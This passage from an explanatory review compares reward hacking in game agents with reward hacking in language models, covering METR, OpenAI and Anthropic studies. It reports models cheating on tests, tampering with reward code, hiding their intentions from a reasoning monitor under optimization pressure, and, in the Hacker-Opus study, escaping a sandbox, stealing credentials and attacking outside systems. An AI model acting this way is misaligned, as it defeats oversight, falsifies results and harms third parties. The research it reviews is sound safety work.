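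### Hacking in tests and hacking learned in training

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. The models in the chess study, Hack-Verifiable Environments and Incident-Arena weren't rewarded either, because they had finished training. These studies measure how models behave when a check has a loophole, but they don't directly show that verifiable rewards taught the models to look for one.

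METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned rewards, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. This is plausible and fits the chess results, since the reasoning models had presumably been trained more on verifiable rewards than the chat models. But the two groups also differ in other ways, including capability. METR also allows that a model may treat a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

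*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI assistants, offers some direct evidence from training in which the benchmark's automatic check served as the reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that handled the less rigid parts of the check and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this. The weak point was a neural network inside a supposedly verifiable reward, so the case partly repeats what happens with reward models.

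*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is better evidence about ordinary tests. According to Roth and colleagues, it found that o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, hacked spontaneously in coding environments. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, and this monitor detected the hacking well. They then penalized the agent during training whenever the monitor caught it. This worked under light optimization, but under heavier optimization the agent kept hacking and stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

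The monitor had become a learned proxy, and the agent overoptimized against it, as chat models do against a reward model. METR therefore suggests using a monitor only to find exploits, then fixing the scoring function, so that the agent gains nothing by hiding its reasoning from the monitor.

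## What game results predicted about language models and what they missed

By 2020, researchers who had watched game agents exploit their rewards had published several forecasts about more capable systems. Researchers can now check these forecasts against language models.

### Forecasts made between 2016 and 2020

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes six ways reward hacking can arise. Many of its examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. The paper appeared three years before Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models.

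In 2018, Leike and colleagues added forecasts that drew partly on the Atari experiments with learned rewards. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues based theirs on a list of real examples that Krakovna had started in April 2018 with 30 entries. When the list had grown to about 50, it still contained no case of an agent taking control of its reward channel.

Several of the forecasts are about reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward instead of exploiting a mistake in what the reward measures.

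| Source | Date | Claim | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Reward hacking will probably become more common as agents and environments become more complex | Mixed: exploits became more intricate, but not clearly more frequent |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Agents may exploit a learned reward that gives some inputs extreme scores | Correct for Atari agents and for language models |
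| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Fixing a learned reward before training may create new weaknesses | Correct: agents exploited frozen reward models |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Capping the reward stops rare, extreme payoffs but not ordinary cheating | Correct: models cheat on tests that pay at most 1 |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Agents with enough freedom of action could tamper with their reward | Correct: language models altered scoring software |
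| Leike and colleagues | 2018 | Feedback during training lets users correct the loopholes an agent finds | Partly correct: it helps, but errors that labelers share remain |
| Leike and colleagues | 2018 | Tampering may not be a problem in practice if developers design their software well | Undecided: tampering occurred where developers had left files exposed |
| Krakovna's list | 2018–2020 | Agents have not taken control of their reward channel, probably because they have too few possible actions | Supported: tampering appeared once models could run commands |
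| Krakovna and colleagues | 2020 | Better algorithms can find intricate exploits that weaker ones miss | Correct in several simulations and some tests of language models |
| Krakovna and colleagues | 2020 | Agents outside a simulator could change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy | Open: flattery mostly exploits preferences that people already have |

These predictions came before the outcomes, but most were hard to get wrong because they gave no rates or deadlines. For example, Leike and colleagues expected that a higher-performing agent would be more likely to surprise its designers with unintended behaviour. They also said that it might behave better because it would be more competent at avoiding unsafe states, so either result would have fitted what they wrote.

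The remark about limited actions deserves more credit because it could have been proved wrong. If agents had failed to tamper only because they had too few actions, agents with more actions should tamper, and language models did. The test isn't perfect, because language models also know far more about software than Atari agents do.

Games supplied only part of the evidence for the 2016 forecasts. Amodei and colleagues mention agents that used glitches to win video games, but they also cite online advertising, the evolved circuit that turned into a radio, and Goodhart's law from economics. OpenAI's account of the circling boat, which became the standard illustration of their argument, came out later that year.

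Later collections are easier to criticize for hindsight. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with the boat and ends with this year's cyberattacks by AI agents. Dharna and colleagues also connect old failures to new ones. The examples are real, but someone who knows how language models turned out can choose the game exploits that resemble their failures and leave out those that don't, such as box surfing, which has little in common with flattery.

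### Network size and sudden shifts in behaviour

The most directly tested forecast is that more capable agents hack their rewards more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on a separate reward they had defined as the true one.

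They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In three smaller checks, they trained *Riverraid* agents for longer, gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, and increased virus testing in the pandemic simulation so that the agent had better information.

Larger networks usually received more proxy reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts phase transitions.

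The clearest example comes from a simulated highway where cars join from a ramp and the agent controls some of the vehicles. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the other cars could keep moving.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the reward. Twenty cars are on a 3-kilometre stretch and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds each. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, and the average speed across all 21 cars rises to 28.6. But if the simulation ends after half an hour and counts that time as the waiting car's commute, the average commute rises from 120 seconds to 181.

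Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted the ramp blocking, because those networks never did it. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%, one detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. All three detectors in their main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task. A KL penalty limits this same kind of difference, which was an unreliable sign of reward hacking in these tests.

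Two of the five failures depend heavily on the choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more than smaller ones did, and failed only because the true reward was the cost of treatment, which rose. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost points for the political damage of restricting people before hospitals had begun to fill. A public health official might well prefer that policy. The other three failures are more convincing, but all come from traffic simulations.

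In *Riverraid*, by contrast, larger networks did not lower the true reward, which was the game score. One faulty reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks trained on it shot less, but they survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their scores rose. With the second faulty reward, larger networks caused no drop in the true reward, but longer training eventually did. A bigger network and more training can therefore have different effects even in the same game.

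### Mixed results on capability in language models

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues together with Gao and colleagues for the claim that reward hacking grows as optimization pushes harder against a faulty proxy. Both studies support that claim, but citing them together blurs their disagreement about the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues found no more overoptimization in a language model five times as large. They got a similar result when they replaced their 12-million-parameter reward model with one of 3 billion.

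Their tentative explanation draws on the Bayesian view of RLHF. A larger language model may better imitate the people whose examples it learned from, which gives it a better starting point without making it a stronger optimizer. Pan and colleagues' agents learned from the proxy reward, so network size may have determined which strategies they could learn.

The two studies also covered very different ranges of size. A study that spans a fivefold increase could easily miss a threshold that appears somewhere in a thousandfold increase. Gao and colleagues saw only smooth curves, though they thought more capable models might bring phase changes.

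More recent tests compare finished models from different companies. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, which makes coding software, and two benchmarks for coding agents, ImpossibleBench and SpecBench. Here they are next to the earlier studies:

| Study | What differed | Did greater capability bring more hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | In five of nine cases |
| Gao and colleagues | Language model size | No |
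| Raychev and colleagues | Language model size | It depended on the kind of judge |
| Cursor | Finished models | Generally yes, except among GPT models |
| ImpossibleBench | Finished models | Generally yes, except among Claude models |
| SpecBench | Finished models | No, more capable models hacked less |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the rewards work. A unit test gives the same reward for a correct program as for a fake one, so a model that can solve the task gets no extra reward by cheating. In the traffic task, blocking the ramp gave a higher reward than merging, and getting better at merging didn't change that.

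Consider a model that cheats only on tasks it can't solve. If it solves a share $s$ of the tasks and finds an exploit for a share $e$ of the rest, its rate of hacking is

$$h = (1-s)\,e$$

A weak model with $s = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$ hacks 8% of the tasks. A better one with $s = 0.5$ and $e = 0.6$ hacks 30%. A very strong one with $s = 0.95$ and $e = 0.9$ hacks only 4.5%, but on harder tasks, of which it solves only 30%, it hacks 63%. On a fixed set of tasks, hacking can rise and later fall as models improve, even if their tendency to cheat does not decrease.

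This fits a result that Rogero reports from Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which models that didn't hack standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. It doesn't explain why the exceptions in the table are whole families of models. Those exceptions suggest that a developer's training methods matter as well as capability.

Krakovna and colleagues' forecast was about how intricate the exploits would be, not how often models would use them, and the evidence on intricacy is better. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and tried to decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. A model that couldn't recognize the benchmark or decode the answers would not have found this exploit however long it tried.

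### Gradual decline and human tastes

Many game exploits are easy to recognize by watching the agent play, as when the boat goes in circles instead of racing. Overoptimized text usually gets worse gradually, for example by becoming slightly longer and more repetitive, and no single answer marks where the decline starts. The Atari experiments showed that a learned reward could rise while performance fell, but they gave little indication of what this would look like in prose.

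Game results also only partly predicted that language models would exploit the tastes of the people who rate them. The closest early case came from robotics research, where a simulated robot hand only seemed to grasp a ball. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it hovered between the camera and the object. A second camera would have revealed the trick, but an extra view doesn't help when a model flatters a user who likes being flattered.

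A reward model can also favor features that its designers did not intend to reward. Several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's April 2026 explanation, OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on outputs from the trained ones, and the new models picked up the same pattern.

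Amodei and colleagues gave a good warning about this kind of feedback loop in 2016, using an example from advertising rather than games. An algorithm that displays popular ads in larger type makes them even more popular, until the number of clicks no longer shows which ads are useful.

### Exploits that the model explains in writing

Researchers watching an Atari agent play Q\*bert never found out why the blinking cubes produced so many points, and such agents give no reasons for what they do. Reasoning models, however, often write down their plans. Rogero reproduces reasoning from an OpenAI model in training that considers skipping the real work on a coding test and ends with "Let's hack." He also quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning.

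Some exploits are much easier to catch in language models than they were in games because a monitor can read the model's reasoning, provided that developers don't train the model against that monitor. In 28% of the episodes in Thaman's benchmark, however, the reasoning included no rationale for the exploit.

Language models' written reasoning also suggests a kind of agent that game results did little to predict. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The boat found the lagoon by trial and error and repeated actions that had earned points, whereas a reward-seeking model could work out how to exploit a grader it has never encountered.

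OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tested what o3 did when human instructions conflicted with the grading algorithm. As Rogero describes the study, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on assumptions about what users, developers and the grader preferred. In the tests, the model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed.

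Language models can learn to reward hack from text about reward hacking, which an agent that learned only from the screen of an Atari game could not do. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. This increased or decreased the models' reward hacking, depending on the documents. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

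### From reward hacking to other misconduct

An agent that learns to drive a boat in circles in a game has few other ways to misbehave, because all it can do is steer. Game results therefore couldn't show whether an agent that learns to cheat on one task becomes less trustworthy in general.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied in a controlled setting how specification gaming can develop into more concerning behaviour. They trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed, and some of the models went on to overwrite their own reward. Harmlessness training made little difference to how often they did so. After the researchers trained away easily detected misbehaviour, models still sometimes overwrote their reward when they could do so undetected.

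In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which extended the study of reward hacking to the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its real models. Rogero reports that learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. RLHF afterwards removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual chats would have concluded that RLHF had solved the problem.

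The more successful remedy was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the tests, but the intuition is that it is then following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the exploit. Rogero says that researchers don't understand well why this works and have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences. The method has no counterpart for the boat-racing agent, because that agent took no instructions.

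In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) followed up with a larger experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which the developer made little effort to prevent and detect reward hacking.

The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to hack in training and went much further in simulated cybersecurity tests. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. In one simulation, its instructions permitted no targets outside the test, but it attacked a third party's system even after describing that system as real. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The model it was trained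 from never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack in these tests.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or where misconduct would not earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, whereas sabotage of safety research was one of the main findings of the 2025 study. Hacker-Opus seems willing to do almost anything for a high score on its current task but does little harm otherwise, a narrower pattern than the general misconduct Anthropic reported earlier.

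Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent real cyberattacks by AI agents. The comparison between Hacker-Opus and its starting model supports this conclusion. But Hacker-Opus had also gone through a large amount of additional reinforcement learning, so the comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of hacking from the effects of the extra training.

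### The game evidence that transferred best

The Atari experiments with frozen reward models predicted the most about RLHF, partly because the method was the same. Leike and colleagues used these results in 2018 to argue for collecting feedback throughout training. Language models later exploited frozen reward models too, and they gained much of the same benefit from ongoing feedback.

The StarCraft and NetHack exploits, which relied on software faults, have been better precedents for coding agents than exploits that relied on faulty physics, because a unit test can also reward something that only looks like success.

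It is harder to judge whether the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found also occur in language models. None of the studies compared here varied language model size over as wide a range while holding the reward and training method fixed, so the smooth curves from two model sizes don't rule such shifts out.

AlphaZero's clean record transferred worst, since it didn't carry over even to chess once language models had access to the computer running the game.
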